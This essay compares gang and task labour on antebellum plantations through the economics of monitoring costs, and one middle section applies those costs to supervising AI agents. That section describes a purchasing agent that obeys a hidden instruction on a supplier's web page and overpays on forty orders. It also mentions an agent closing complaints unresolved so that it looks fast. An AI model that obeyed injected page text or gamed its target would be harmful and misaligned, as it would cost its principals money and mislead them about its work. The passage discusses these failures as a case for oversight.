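# Gang and task labour on antebellum plantations, and the cost of overseeing many AI agents at once

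## The two labour systems and the problem of monitoring

The gang system and the task system were the two main ways in which planters in the American South organised the field work of enslaved people before the Civil War. Under the gang system, people worked in groups all day, at a pace enforced by an overseer (a hired manager, usually white) or a driver (an enslaved foreman). Under the task system, each person had a fixed amount of work for the day and kept whatever time remained after finishing it. The choice between the systems was partly about supervision, since no planter could see what a hundred people in several fields were doing. A person who runs many AI programs at once has a supervision problem of similar form, despite the other differences between software and human beings held by force.

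Both systems rested on ownership and violence. Planters could sell the people who worked for them, and overseers and drivers whipped those who worked too slowly, left a task unfinished or ran away. Planters also wrote most of the surviving records. In *Work and Culture* (1982), a study of the South Carolina and Georgia coast, Philip Morgan applies to enslaved workers a remark about English farm labourers, that no one "has left more scanty records of his achievements". He partly fills this gap with testimony that freed people gave in the 1870s to the Southern Claims Commission, a federal body that heard claims for property lost to Union troops. Much of the other evidence comes from travellers, especially Frederick Law Olmsted, a New York journalist who toured the South in the 1850s, opposed slavery and shared many of the racial prejudices of his time.

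### A day in a hoe gang

The most profitable estate Olmsted visited grew cotton on a tributary of the Mississippi. In *The Cotton Kingdom* (1861), he reports seeing people at work there before sunrise and after sunset. They stopped at about eight for breakfast and again around noon, usually for half an hour to an hour, as the overseer or driver saw fit. One hoe gang of nearly two hundred people, drawn from two plantations, crossed the field in parallel lines while a driver walked behind, cracking his whip and shouting "Shove your hoe, there!" Olmsted rode through the lines at a canter several times and did not see one person look up. According to a Victorian magazine's retelling of his travels, in Dickens Journals Online, the hoe gang on another plantation stopped only long enough to eat dinner in the field, while the people who ploughed rested longer because their animals needed it.

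Planters used more than the whip to set the pace. Claus Meyer's encyclopedia article *Gang System* describes how they picked a strong worker to lead and made the others keep up. For sowing cotton they further divided the work among groups of three, in which a skilled hand opened the hole, a weaker one dropped the seed and another covered it. Each person's speed then depended on the person in front. But the day generally ended at sundown however much had been done, so nobody in the gang gained anything by working fast.

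### A day at a task

On a Georgia rice plantation that Olmsted describes in *A Journey in the Seaboard Slave States* (1856), the driver began work in a field by dividing the ground into tasks with stakes and a five-foot rod. With a boy to set the stakes, he could lay out forty acres a day in half-acre pieces. He showed each person what to do and stayed until the work was finished. If someone hurried and did the work badly, he made that person go over it again. If he had misjudged the difficulty of the ground, he could excuse people from finishing, but he was not allowed to lengthen the task.

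The owner rated his field hands by strength. Children started at about twelve as quarter hands, assigned a quarter of an adult's task, and rose through half and three-quarter hands to full hands. People moved back down the scale as they aged or if they fell sick.

The oldest and most common task was a quarter of an acre, a square with sides of 105 feet, which one person could be made to weed in a day. Morgan finds this unit in use by the middle of the eighteenth century. In 1786 an absentee owner in Georgia sent his manager a 105-foot chain for marking out the fields. In 1873 a freedman named Peter Way could still state the rule that five poles of twenty-one feet make a task. Some tidewater rice fields later had larger squares, with sides of 150 feet, because flooding killed weeds and reduced the hoeing.

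Witnesses differ about when the working day ended. Richard Cummings, a former field hand, told the claims commissioners that an industrious man sometimes finished at twelve, one or two o'clock. Scipio King sometimes did two tasks in a day and had the next day free. People used their free time to grow crops and raise pigs and poultry, some of which they sold. On the Georgia plantation, Olmsted saw one or two people leave the field soon after one o'clock and met a dozen or more going home between three and four.

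Testimony that the abolitionist Theodore Weld published in 1839, excerpted in Sage American History's *First Hand Views of Slavery*, is much grimmer. On the plantation it describes, a few of the strongest workers finished before sunset, others worked until eight or nine at night, and anyone who fell short was flogged. Both sets of evidence are slanted. The claimants had to show that they had owned property, which gave them a reason to stress their free time, and Weld was collecting evidence against slavery. Daniel Littlefield, in *The Varieties of Slave Labor*, concedes that perhaps most workers did not finish with time to spare, though enough did to give the others hope.

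Task workers could also be organised in gangs. The Georgia rice workers Olmsted described went out in groups of twenty or more under a driver, and he called those groups gangs. The systems differed in what the planter fixed, which was hours under the gang system and an amount of work under the task system. A single plantation could switch between them. Women burning stubble on the rice land were working by the day instead of by the task because heavy rain had made some of the ground harder to clear than the rest. The owner inspected the ground and said that they had covered no more than a quarter of what task work usually covered. He blamed laziness, but the wet ground that had led him to suspend the tasks may explain a good deal of the shortfall.

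### Regions, crops and the chain of command

English planters developed gang labour on the sugar islands of the Caribbean. In the United States it prevailed on the tobacco plantations of Virginia and Maryland, across the Cotton Belt and on the sugar plantations of the Gulf coast. Planters on the coast of South Carolina and Georgia, who grew rice and long-fibred Sea Island cotton, used the task system. Morgan's evidence from plantation journals, planters' letters and freed people contradicts some popular summaries that list rice as a gang crop. The pattern depended partly on how closely each crop needed watching and how easily a planter could measure one person's work on it.

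Once tasks were customary on the coast, planters also set them for work other than growing rice. The National Park Service reports that on one Sea Island plantation, the daily task was 20 to 30 pounds for workers ginning cotton (separating it from its seeds) and three barrels for a barrel maker. Meyer thinks most enslaved people before the Civil War probably worked in a gang at some point in their lives. Littlefield treats gang and task labour as two extremes between which planters mixed methods from job to job.

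Several layers of people stood between the owner and the field. Olmsted believed the owner of the Mississippi estate was making his second visit in five years. A resident manager ran the estate's four adjoining plantations. Each had an overseer who directed well over a hundred hands, with drivers working under him. The manager and the four overseers were the only white men living on the estate, and each lived more than a mile from the next.

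The Georgia rice plantation had the same formal chain of command, but the owner often gave orders directly to his drivers, who knew the fields better than the overseer did and frequently decided when to flood them. He said he would not have employed an overseer if the law had not required a white man on the plantation.

### What it costs an owner to delegate

Planters argued about how the two systems affected supervision, and Morgan quotes an example from each side. In 1786 William Butler, a close observer of rice growing, complained that his neighbours scattered people over a field in tasks. He wanted them in gangs, where they would be "more immediately under the Superintendants Eyes". An 1833 account of Hopeton, a Georgia sugar plantation whose managers preferred measuring work to watching it, praised tasks for encouraging the workers and for making watchful superintendence and "incessant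 driving" unnecessary.

Economists have a general account of this problem. In a 1976 paper, Michael Jensen and William Meckling defined an agency relationship as a contract under which one party, the principal, engages another, the agent, to act on the principal's behalf and gives the agent some power to decide. When the two have different interests or information, the relationship has agency costs. The principal spends money on monitoring, and the agent spends something on bonding, which means giving assurances or accepting limits on what it may do. The residual loss is the value still lost because the agent decides differently from how the principal would have decided.

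The definition fits an overseer, who signed a contract. It fits an enslaved field worker badly, because he or she had agreed to nothing. What carries over is the owner's side of the account: he could not see everything, so he paid to watch, paid to measure or bore the loss. For one worker the sum is:

monitoring cost = (supervisor's pay ÷ workers supervised) + cost of measuring output + loss from unnoticed faults

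Overseers on the Mississippi estate earned between $500 and $1,000 a year and each supervised more than a hundred hands, so their pay came to less than $10 a hand. The manager told Olmsted that it would be more economical to have one white man to every fifty hands, but he could not find enough men he trusted. The change would have at least doubled overseers' pay per hand, so he must have expected closer supervision to bring in more than the extra salaries would cost.

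Measuring took little labour by comparison, at least for work that could be measured by area. A driver and a boy who spent a day staking out forty acres in half-acre tasks used a fortieth of a day's labour on each of the eighty tasks. But the driver then had to stay and inspect the quality of the work, so the first term did not disappear under the task system.

The last term is the hardest to observe, even when a driver is watching the gang. Meyer quotes a South Carolina cotton planter who complained that a worker could cut up a plant undetected unless someone was looking at that very stalk. On the Mississippi estate, a girl of about eighteen slipped out of her gang as it moved fields after dinner, and the driver did not notice. The overseer found her by chance, flogged her with a rawhide whip, and told Olmsted that otherwise half the plantation would have followed her example. Severe punishment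 made up for the watching he could not do. The sum leaves out the harm to her because it counts only the owner's expenses.

### The same three costs with AI agents

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser, a database or a payment system, without a person approving each step. The user sets the goal and the limits, then has little to do while the agent works. Starting a second agent takes only another copy of the software and more computing time, so one person can soon have several working on separate jobs at once. Agents also hand work to each other. A user may instruct one agent, called an orchestrator, which divides the job among specialist agents that also use tools.

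Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, apply Jensen and Meckling's theory to such systems. They imagine a manufacturer that lets an agent reorder supplies, spending up to 50,000 rupees an order. The agent reads the stock records, compares suppliers' quotes and buys. One supplier's web page contains a hidden instruction to treat a rival's quotes as unavailable. The agent follows it and places forty orders at 20 per cent above the market price before the monthly review. If every order was at the limit, the company has overpaid by about 333,000 rupees.

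This example includes all three costs from the plantation case: supervision, checking the output, and losses from unnoticed faults. Somebody could have followed the agent's steps and noticed that it was ignoring a supplier, but that takes a person's time. Comparing each invoice with the market price would have cost less but required a reliable price. The company did neither until the end of the month and bore the loss. Adding agents lowers the cost of supervision per agent, but it also leaves less attention for each one, so the loss from unnoticed faults is likely to grow.

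Training can leave a model pursuing aims that its developers did not intend, so Darapaneni and colleagues' claim that an artificial agent has no interests of its own is too strong as a general statement. But they are right that work can depart from what the principal wanted even where no interests conflict. Instructions are incomplete, so an agent told to resolve customers' complaints quickly may close them unresolved. The agent may rely on information that the principal never sees, like the supplier's page, and the principal often sees only the results, not the actions that led to them. Incentive pay, the usual remedy for managers, does not work on AI agents, which leaves review and built-in limits.

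They approach AI agents through corporate finance and the economics of information security, and do not mention plantations. Morgan studied the task system as labour history, decades before such software existed. The economics of delegation connects the two subjects.

Long chains of delegation make the problem worse. If each handover between agents loses 3 per cent of what the user meant, five handovers lose about 14 per cent and ten lose about 26 per cent. Darapaneni and colleagues also write down how much review is worth paying for. Let *a* be the share of actions that an agent takes without review, *c* the cost of reviewing one action, *h* the expected harm from an unreviewed one, and β the extent to which errors spread through other unreviewed actions. The expected cost per action is then:

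T(a) = c(1 − a) + ha(1 + βa)

If errors do not spread, β is zero, and a person should review every action when harm exceeds the cost of review and none otherwise. If errors do spread, each additional unreviewed action adds more harm than the one before, and the unreviewed share that minimizes total cost is (c − h) ÷ 2βh, provided that this lies between zero and one. With β at 1.5 and harm at three-tenths of the review cost, the formula gives 0.78, so a person should check about a fifth of the actions. With harm at eight-tenths of the review cost, it gives 0.08, so a person should check nearly all of them.

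The formula overestimates reviewers by assuming that a reviewed action does no harm. The driver in the Mississippi cotton field, for example, was watching his gang when the girl left it. The numbers are also only illustrative. Darapaneni and colleagues know of no estimate from a working deployment of the harm per unreviewed action or of how far errors spread, and they say the field needs to measure these first.

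## Why rice planters set tasks and sugar planters drove gangs

The cost of watching and measuring work varied by crop, and Morgan uses this variation to explain why planters in the lowcountry, the coastal plain of South Carolina and Georgia, set tasks. They already knew of gang labour as an alternative. Tobacco and sugar planters were running gangs before South Carolinians took up rice, and many of the colony's first settlers came from Barbados, where they must have managed gangs themselves.

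The lowcountry planters departed from that model early. In 1712 the clergy of South Carolina complained that enslaved people were growing enough "for themselves" to feed and clothe their families. Their owners must have left them some time of their own, though perhaps little more than Sundays. In 1751 Johann Bolzius, a German pastor in Georgia, described a clearer rule, under which people who had done "their required day's work" then planted corn, potatoes, peanuts and melons for themselves. By then planters also set tasks away from the fields, such as pounding seven mortars of rice or splitting a hundred fence poles.

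### Supervision and measurement, crop by crop

Morgan thinks the crop mattered most, because crops differed greatly in how much direct supervision they needed and how easily a planter could measure one person's output. Tasks suited crops that needed little supervision and made each person's output easy to measure. He calls this the most satisfactory answer to the question of origins, though not a complete one.

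Tobacco needed care from the seedbed to the cask. Hong describes the year's work in *The Geography of Time and Labor*. Growers burned over a bed in January, sowed it in February and covered it with brush in March. Over the summer they transplanted the seedlings into hills, fought flies, and picked off worms and unwanted shoots. Then they cut, cured, stripped and packed the leaves. Planters kept small gangs under close watch throughout. A planter could have measured the ground to work out how many plants someone had gone over, but not whether that person had removed the worms.

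Sugar planters had a different reason for using gangs. Cut cane soured quickly, so the people cutting it, carting it and feeding it into the mill had to keep pace with one another. A cutter who finished a task at two o'clock and went home would have left the mill short of cane. Cane was also so bulky that weighing each person's share would have cost far more than for other crops. Sugar work required exertion and timing, while tobacco work required attention. Fenoaltea's *Slavery and Supervision in Comparative Perspective* built a similar contrast into an economic model.

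Planters in the British West Indies also grew coffee and pimento (allspice), and they set tasks for both. Neither crop needed much supervision, and anyone with a scale could weigh a picker's basket of berries. Morgan suggests that tasks may have begun with the harvest and spread to the rest of the year's work. A bookkeeper in Jamaica reported that every job on a coffee plantation was done by the task except drying the berries, which "required constant attention".

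Morgan's best evidence comes from Jamaica. Sugar and coffee planters there lived under the same laws, bought people from the same ships and knew one another's methods, yet they organised work differently. Even on a single coffee estate, the labour system changed for the one operation that required supervision.

Morgan describes rice as a hardy plant that needed only a few fairly simple operations. He points to seventeenth-century Lombardy, where landowners greatly expanded rice growing with temporary labourers from far away. Work that needs little supervision can still be very hard, and Chaplin (1992), in *Tidal Rice Cultivation and the Problem of Slavery*, describes months of hoeing weeds in ankle-deep or even knee-deep mud.

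### Ditches and chains

Planters could measure coffee work most easily at the harvest, and rice work during cultivation, because the rice fields were already divided. Chaplin describes how inland rice planters made enslaved workers drain swamps, cut the land into squares with ditches and surround it with banks to keep the water out. This was done to control water, but as the historian Ulrich B. Phillips pointed out in 1918, the ditches also marked off convenient units of work.

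Someone still had to lay out the individual plots inside those boundaries. The Georgia absentee who sent his manager a 105-foot chain in 1786 expected it to "save a great deal of time" and make the layout more exact. A square with sides one chain long covers 11,025 square feet, about 1 per cent more than a quarter of an acre. Four such squares made a field 210 feet on each side, the usual pattern for inland rice and later for sea island cotton. Tidewater planters laid out fields of 300 by 150 feet, each containing two 150-foot squares. Each square was about 3 per cent larger than half an acre. These errors hardly mattered as long as everyone used the same measure.

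Once a person had a marked square to hoe, a driver could see from the bank how much of it was finished, though not how well the work was done. The planter could also use the plots to record how much work had been done. Henry Ferguson, who had spent seventeen years in South Carolina and Georgia, could state exactly how much land his workers had cleared because he had measured their tasks. For this reason, *Theoretical perspectives on accounting for labor on slave plantations* treats tasks as a forerunner of standard costing, in which a manager compares actual work with a set norm. It describes the gang, by contrast, as a system that relied mainly on physical force.

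The task became so familiar a unit that freed people used it to measure distance. One told the claims commissioners in the 1870s that a Mr Mallard's house stood "about four or five tasks" from a neighbour's, which Morgan converts to 420 to 525 feet.

In 1786 William Butler argued for keeping rice workers in gangs under a superintendent's eye, so not everyone thought the crop could be grown without close supervision. English critics of piecework were making a similar point at the time, and one alleged that employers agreed to it only to avoid having to watch their men. Butler knew the crop well, so his advice is evidence that planters could have grown rice with gangs instead of tasks, though he admitted that most of them did not.

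How much a supervisor can see also depends on how the planter divides the work. Littlefield, in his essay for the National Humanities Center, describes gang labour as a later stage of plantation development. In the early years, each worker did many different jobs with little supervision. Planters then broke cultivation into simple steps that a driver could watch closely. Planters could therefore partly change how much supervision a crop needed, which weakens any explanation that treats this need as a fixed property of the plant.

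### Absent owners

Phillips himself preferred another explanation. Rice planters left their estates in the warm months to escape malaria. They therefore needed a routine that would run "with more or less automatic regularity" without them, and a fixed daily task provided one.

Morgan replies that West Indian sugar planters also began living away from their estates early, yet they kept their gangs. The Mississippi cotton estate Olmsted described, which had a huge hoe gang and a rarely seen owner, is another counterexample. An absent owner needed somebody to run the estate, and that person could either drive a gang or check tasks. Morgan accepts only that absence may have helped the task system spread faster once it existed.

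### African knowledge of rice

Peter Wood and Littlefield argued in the 1970s and early 1980s that some Africans whom slave traders brought to early South Carolina already knew how to grow rice. Chaplin agrees that such people were instrumental in creating the first inland plantations. The Lowcountry Digital History Initiative's *Hidden Voices* emphasises women, who in West Africa taught their daughters to plant, process and cook rice, and passed on these skills in the lowcountry. This expertise might help explain the task system, since people who understood the crop better than their owners could have used that knowledge to win some say over their working day.

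Morgan found the argument attractive but doubted it. Of the people traders brought to South Carolina before 1740 whose region of origin is known, only 15 per cent came from rice-growing areas, by his count. White settlers left no record of valuing these captives' knowledge of rice. And many West Africans who grew rice had never irrigated it, whereas South Carolinians did so from early on.

In *Agency and Diaspora in Atlantic History*, Eltis, Morgan and Richardson later tested the wider claim against records of slaving voyages. African rice growing was concentrated in Upper Guinea, the coast from present-day Senegal to Liberia, which supplied about a fifth of the Africans taken to the lowcountry before 1750. That share rose to nearly three-fifths between 1750 and 1776, but by then the quarter-acre task was already standard. Few people can have brought the knowledge through Barbados either,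 since Eltis and colleagues estimate that perhaps one in a hundred of the Africans who reached the island before 1700 knew anything about growing rice.

Their comparison with other colonies is more useful for explaining tasks. Before 1750 the tobacco planters of the Chesapeake took almost exactly the same share of people from Upper Guinea as the lowcountry did, and they used gangs. After 1700 the Caribbean received seven times as many people from Upper Guinea as South Carolina and Georgia did, and its sugar planters also used gangs. If knowledge of rice was enough to win a task system, it was enough only where people grew rice, so the explanation still depends on the crop.

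Morgan co-wrote the article, so it is not an independent check on his earlier judgement. A head count also cannot rule out that a small group of skilled people had great influence on the first plantations, as historians have claimed about early Louisiana. But knowing how to grow rice is different from having a custom of dividing the day between the owner's work and one's own, and the voyage records contain no evidence for or against such a custom.

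### Cotton under two systems

Cotton is a better test of whether supervision or measurement mattered more, because for tobacco, sugar, coffee and rice the two considerations never clearly favour different labour systems. Cotton needed close attention, especially when workers hoed and thinned the young plants, but a planter could also measure the ground they hoed and weigh what they picked. It should therefore have been a gang crop everywhere if the need for supervision decided the system, and a task crop if ease of measurement did.

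Cotton planters used both systems. Most of those in upcountry South Carolina, who grew short-fibred cotton, used gangs from the start. Planters on the coast, who took up long-fibred sea island cotton in the 1790s, adopted tasks, though some had expected to use gangs. In 1796 a lowcountry planter from Georgia told readers of a Charleston newspaper that there was "no possibility of tasking" in cotton. Within a few years his neighbours were doing it, and by the early nineteenth century they had settled tasks for every stage of the work, from preparing the ground to sorting the cotton and picking out specks. Those tasks hardly changed before the Civil War.

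Morgan suggests that the coastal planters kept the system they knew because it was making them rich. One estimate put the return on a late colonial rice plantation with forty enslaved workers at 25 per cent a year, more than twice what the money could have earned elsewhere. In 1808 cotton planters on Edisto Island averaged between $170 and $260 per field hand. Morgan also suspects that planters had already set tasks for indigo, the crop that sea island cotton replaced, though he found no direct evidence.

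High profits explain why planters were in no hurry to change, but they do not show that tasks produced more than gangs would have. Figures that Chaplin takes from the economic historian Peter Coclanis put South Carolina's rice output at about 563 pounds per head of population in the early 1730s. Output per head then fell in the 1740s and 1750s and recovered only just before the Revolution. Chaplin attributes the swings mainly to the price of rice. Whatever the cause, planters who were settling on the quarter-acre task around 1750 would not have seen output per head rise as they did so.

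The two kinds of cotton differed, which complicates the comparison. *Correcting an Incorrect "Corrective"* (2015), a guest post on a blog about early American history, argues that nobody can credit a difference in picking rates to the seeds alone, because sea island and upland cotton came with profoundly different labour systems. The differences between the plants also make it hard to credit the labour systems to coastal custom. Perhaps something about long-fibred sea island cotton made tasks easier, and custom had little to do with it.

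Silver Bluff, an upland cotton plantation, makes that less likely. Morgan lists it among the few upland plantations that used tasks throughout. Its owner, Christopher Fitzsimmons, lived elsewhere and also had a tidewater plantation, from which he had probably moved workers who were used to tasks. Silver Bluff grew upcountry cotton, so the seed cannot explain the system. Fitzsimmons's absence, which Phillips could have cited as the cause, would not explain why so many absentee owners elsewhere ran gangs.

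Silver Bluff later passed to James Henry Hammond, who became governor of South Carolina and a US senator. He tried to replace tasks with gangs, but the people who worked there much preferred tasks. Morgan, citing the historian Drew Gilpin Faust, reports that Hammond appears to have lost the struggle. The South Carolina Encyclopedia's *Slave Labor* also reports that he tried hard and eventually had to give in. The workers' attachment to an established custom seems to have prevailed, even though Hammond had legal power over everyone on the estate and a crop that other planters grew with gangs.

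Morgan allows for this. He writes that once tasks had become a way of life, planters found ways around the "otherwise powerful dictates" of the crops. In his account, the crop explains why tasks began and custom explains why they spread. That is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test, because he can attribute any exception to custom. Rice planters who used gangs from the beginning would count against him, as would planters who set tasks on a delicate, hard-to-measure crop in a place with no history of tasks.

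Sugar came close to providing such a test, because some lowcountry planters tried growing it by the task in the 1820s and 1830s. One authority recommended a hundred plants to a row and expected two hands to plant or cut a task a day. Hopeton, the Georgia plantation whose 1833 description praised measured work, used tasks "whenever the nature of the work admits of it". Lowcountry sugar failed, but Morgan cannot say whether tasks were to blame. He also notes that sugar was not always grown by gangs, at least after emancipation.

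Besides crop and custom, the size of the estate mattered. According to the South Carolina Encyclopedia, it largely determined whether farmers fifty miles inland used the task system, because those with only a few enslaved workers usually had too much work to let anyone stop early. The encyclopedia calls the origin of the task system "not entirely clear". It also reports that some upcountry planters used gangs to cultivate cotton but set tasks for the harvest. This fits Morgan's two considerations well, since cultivation was delicate work that planters wanted to watch, while the harvest could be weighed.

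### What the workers could refuse

Hammond's defeat raises the possibility that enslaved people had helped create the task system as well as defend it later. In Chaplin's account, weeding gave them leverage. Irrigation fed the weeds as well as the rice, and by late spring a planter could lose his crop if people ran away. South Carolinians described a bad manager as always "in the grass". In 1774 Josiah Smith, who managed a rice estate for an absent owner, counted on moderate treatment and extra beef and rum to keep people at work through the worst of the weeding. Chaplin concludes that planters had already given up some direct authority over the work.

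This fits closely with Morgan's view that tasks began with planting and weeding. A quarter of an acre was easy to measure, and the promise of free time gave workers a reason to stay and finish it. The planter's interest in measurement and the worker's interest in a shorter day could have led to the same arrangement. There is too little evidence from before 1750 to show who pressed for it first.

In 1714 South Carolina's legislature forbade enslaved people to plant corn, peas or rice for themselves. Owners ignored the ban. In 1736 the Ball family paid twenty-two enslaved people more than £50 for rice. By 1751 lawmakers had relaxed the rule, allowing enslaved people to sell rice and corn, but only to their own masters. Planters also gained from the trade. Henry Laurens told a new overseer to buy provisions from the plantation's own workers "at the lowest price that they will sell it for". One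 planter reasoned that nobody with a full poultry house, a growing crop and a half-finished canoe would ever run away.

Freed people's choices after emancipation are the clearest evidence of their preferences. In 1865 planters near Georgetown, South Carolina, complained that freed people would not dig or clear ditches, the rice work that most resembled gang labour. An army officer, Colonel Willard, explained that they feared that once the ditches were ready, the planters might insist on hiring them by the month, and they would lose the time that tasks had always left them for their own land and animals. Many soon worked instead under a "two-day" system, which landowners reportedly disliked. By 1880 labourers on the South Carolina sea islands typically worked for the landowner two days a week for ten months of the year, in return for a house, fuel and six acres rent-free.

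Freed people elsewhere in the cotton South also refused to work in gangs. Cotton needed as much hoeing and thinning after emancipation as before, so the crop's requirements cannot fully explain gang labour. They explain why planters wanted to watch workers all day, but planters could do so only while they had the power to compel those workers.

### Women's time under the task system

How much free time people were defending is disputed. In 1822 a proslavery pamphleteer claimed that custom had fixed the same daily task on every plantation. *All the time is work time* (Pruneau 1997), a dissertation on the rice plantations, finds that planters grew rice in different ways and set different tasks, so a person's chance of finishing early depended partly on who owned them. The seasons, the structure of the work and managers' decisions limited how far people could set their own pace. Pruneau concludes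 that the task system differed less from gang labour than most historians have thought.

If she is right, planters gave up less than the usual account implies. A task that filled most of the day let an owner get nearly a gang's hours out of a worker while paying less for supervision. That makes the task system look more like an arrangement that served the planters and less like a victory for the workers. The workers' preference for tasks at Silver Bluff and after the war still makes sense, because even an uncertain chance of leaving the field early was better than none.

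Women had the least control over when their day ended. Pruneau traces this to how planters organised workers and assigned field jobs. The South Carolina Encyclopedia adds that women were less likely than men to learn a trade and so more likely to stay in field work. Many then had more work to do at home. In a 1937 interview quoted by the Lowcountry Digital History Initiative, John Davenport recalled men slipping off to hunt or fish on a Sunday, while women did the washing on Saturday and other nights.

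Relatives could help a slower worker finish, and historians have often named this as one of the main ways people gained free time. Pruneau agrees that it mattered, but finds that such help was limited and sometimes depended on the person's sex. She also compared these patterns of work and help with the women's histories of pregnancy and birth, and finds that the patterns help explain why so many newborns died on the rice coast.

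## Whether gang labour under close watch produced more

Freed people's refusal to work in gangs shows that they disliked the system, but not how much it produced. If closely watched gangs grew far more cotton per worker than other workers did, the extra crop would have been worth many times what an owner spent on overseers and drivers. The economists Robert Fogel and Stanley Engerman argued that gangs did grow far more in *Time on the Cross* (1974), a study of American slavery. By their figures, Southern agriculture in 1859 was 35 per cent more efficient than Northern agriculture, and Southern farms with enslaved workers were 28 per cent more efficient than Southern farms without them.

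Most earlier writers had thought slave labour inefficient, and scholars argued for decades about Fogel and Engerman's figures in *Time on the Cross*. Sutch, who recounts the dispute in *The Economics of African American Slavery* (2018), was one of five scholars who tried to reproduce the calculations for *Reckoning with Slavery* (1976) and reported errors throughout. Eric Hilt, writing in The Economic Historian, says that later research thoroughly discredited the claims in *Time on the Cross* about humane treatment. The efficiency claim has fared better. Weiss, in a review essay on the book, cites a 1995 survey in which only 28 per cent of economists and 35 per cent of historians rejected the view that slave agriculture was efficient compared with free labour.

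### The case for gangs

Fogel and Engerman compared a large plantation to an assembly line. At planting time, ploughmen went first, ridging the ground. Harrowers broke up the clods behind them, a third group made holes at set distances, a fourth dropped in the seed and a fifth raked soil over it. The strongest and fastest workers set the pace, and everyone behind had to keep up.

Once the cotton was growing, two gangs tended it. The hoe gang cut out weeds and surplus cotton plants, and the plough gang followed, loosening the soil and throwing it back around the remaining plants. The hoe gang had to finish in time for the ploughs, and its progress set their pace. Drivers or overseers moved between the two gangs, hurrying each along and inspecting its work. If the gangs really put pressure on each other in this way, close supervision took less effort than it appears, because anyone who slowed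 down held up the people behind.

In 1975 the economic historian Jacob Metzer similarly argued, partly from plantation records, that large planters ran rational, modern businesses and gained from dividing and coordinating labour on a large scale.

Assigning jobs by strength could also raise output. The lecture slides *American Economic History, Spring 2012* (Parman, 2012) give the example of a strong worker who can plough an acre or pick 50 pounds of cotton in a day, and a weaker one who can plough a quarter of an acre or pick 25 pounds. If each spends half the day on each job, together they plough five-eighths of an acre and pick 37.5 pounds. If the weaker worker only picks, and the stronger one ploughs the same five-eighths of an acre before picking, they pick 43.75 pounds, a sixth more.

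This gain doesn't require a driver or a whip, and two members of a farm family could arrange it between themselves. A large plantation just had more people to sort among tasks. The example also simplifies the farming year, since ploughing the cotton ended before the main picking season.

*The gang system and comparative advantage* (Toman, 2005) developed this explanation. In the results that Parman reproduces, an additional man contributed 1.25 times as much to output under the gang system as under the task system, and an additional woman nearly 1.9 times as much. The larger gain for women would make sense if planters with many workers could more easily give women jobs at which they did almost as well as men. But the 1860 census did not record how planters organised field work, so anyone comparing the systems from census data has to infer which farms used gangs, usually from their size. Sutch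 reports a warning from the economic historian Gavin Wright that size does not reveal how a plantation was organised.

Fogel and Engerman relied on size because their results jumped at about sixteen enslaved people, a group that would include roughly five men in their prime. They thought that a smaller farm could not run proper gangs. Parman's slides give their productivity index for 1860, with Northern farms set at 100:

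| Region | No enslaved people | 1 to 15 | 16 to 50 | 51 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older seaboard states | 98.4 | 103.3 | 124.9 | 135.1 |
| Newer states further west | 112.7 | 127.2 | 176.1 | 154.7 |

The index is 21 per cent higher on farms with 16 to 50 enslaved people than on those with 1 to 15 in the older states, and 38 per cent higher in the newer ones. This is the best statistical evidence that gang labour produced more, because small slaveholders had the same legal powers over the people they enslaved as large ones did. If the whip alone explained the results, the small farms should have done well too.

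In his later books, Fogel credited gangs with nearly all of the advantage. He wrote in *The Slavery Debates* (2003) that people in gangs on medium-sized and large plantations were on average over 70 per cent more productive than free farmers or enslaved people on small plantations. They worked so intensely, he said, that they produced in about 35 minutes what a free farmer produced in an hour. He named the gang system, along with the blast furnace and electricity, as a technological advance.

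### An index of output over inputs

All these comparisons rest on an index of total factor productivity, which divides a farm's output by a weighted combination of everything used to produce it. San José State University gives a formula that, when the exponents add up to one, is equivalent to:

G = Q ÷ (Lᵃ × Kᵇ × Tᶜ)

Q is the value of output, L is labour, K is capital and T is land. Each exponent reflects its input's share of the farm's income. If two farms use the same inputs and one produces a fifth more, its index is a fifth higher.

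The difference between them could come from better organisation, but also from better soil, good weather or anything else that raises output and that the formula leaves out. A review in The New York Review of Books pointed out that Evsey Domar, the economist who devised this version of the index, called it the "Residual" because he was so worried that people would misinterpret it.

The 35-minute figure probably comes from the index as well. Producing an hour's output in 35 minutes means producing 1.71 times as much per hour. With a labour exponent of 0.6, a plausible value, 71 per cent more work per hour would raise output by 38 per cent, almost exactly the 39 per cent by which Fogel's index put gang plantations ahead of free farms. The claim about minutes therefore seems to be the same result in another form, assuming the whole gap came from harder work.

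Critics attacked nearly every part of the calculation. Because Northern farms grew no cotton, Fogel and Engerman compared the value of each region's crops and livestock products at uniform national prices, rather than physical output. Paul David and Peter Temin, who co-wrote *Reckoning with Slavery*, objected that this measured revenue, which depends on what a farm sells as well as on how well people work. In 1859, cotton yields were unusually high and prices held steady. Wright argued that no other year would have made the South look as productive. When he compared farms with the same mix of crops, he found no advantage for slave labour and no gain from size.

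Estimates of productivity also depend a great deal on how labour is counted. Fogel and Engerman converted people into equivalents of a prime field hand, giving lower weights to women, children and the old, much as planters had done. *Were Antebellum Cotton Plantations Factories in the Field?* (Olmstead and Rhode 2013) compares the conversions that scholars have used. In an earlier study, Fogel and Engerman had argued that a hundred enslaved people supplied the labour of 39 prime hands, while the conventional figure was 50. With the same labour exponent of 0.6, using 39 instead of 50 raises a plantation's productivity index by 16 per cent. Wright found that Fogel and Engerman's weights greatly understated women's work, which made slave farms look more productive than they were.

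Sutch points out that Fogel and Engerman excluded farms that had no enslaved men or an unusual ratio of men to women, and farms that did not grow enough grain for themselves. This bears directly on the threshold, because nearly all of these farms had fewer than sixteen enslaved people. The exclusions therefore probably distorted the result for small farms, and it was in comparison with small farms that gang plantations looked so productive.

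Critics also disputed how Fogel and Engerman measured land. They used its cash value, but Northern land was probably expensive partly because it was near railways. That part of the price had nothing to do with the soil, so including it would make Northern farms look less efficient than they were. Fogel and Engerman tried to correct for location in 1977, and David and Temin replied that the correction had removed land from the calculation altogether.

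Fogel and Engerman also changed their explanation of the efficiency advantage. In 1971 they suggested that Southern farmers were better managers, and in 1974 they added that the workers were of high quality. David and Temin answered that such an index could not measure anyone's diligence, and Fogel and Engerman eventually gave up their claim about the workers. They kept the efficiency figures and attributed the advantage to large plantations and gangs. Weiss quotes a leading textbook that calls the measure robust and the source of the differences a mystery. That seems fair, though "robust" is generous given how much the measure depends on crops and the weights for women.

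### Better cotton further west

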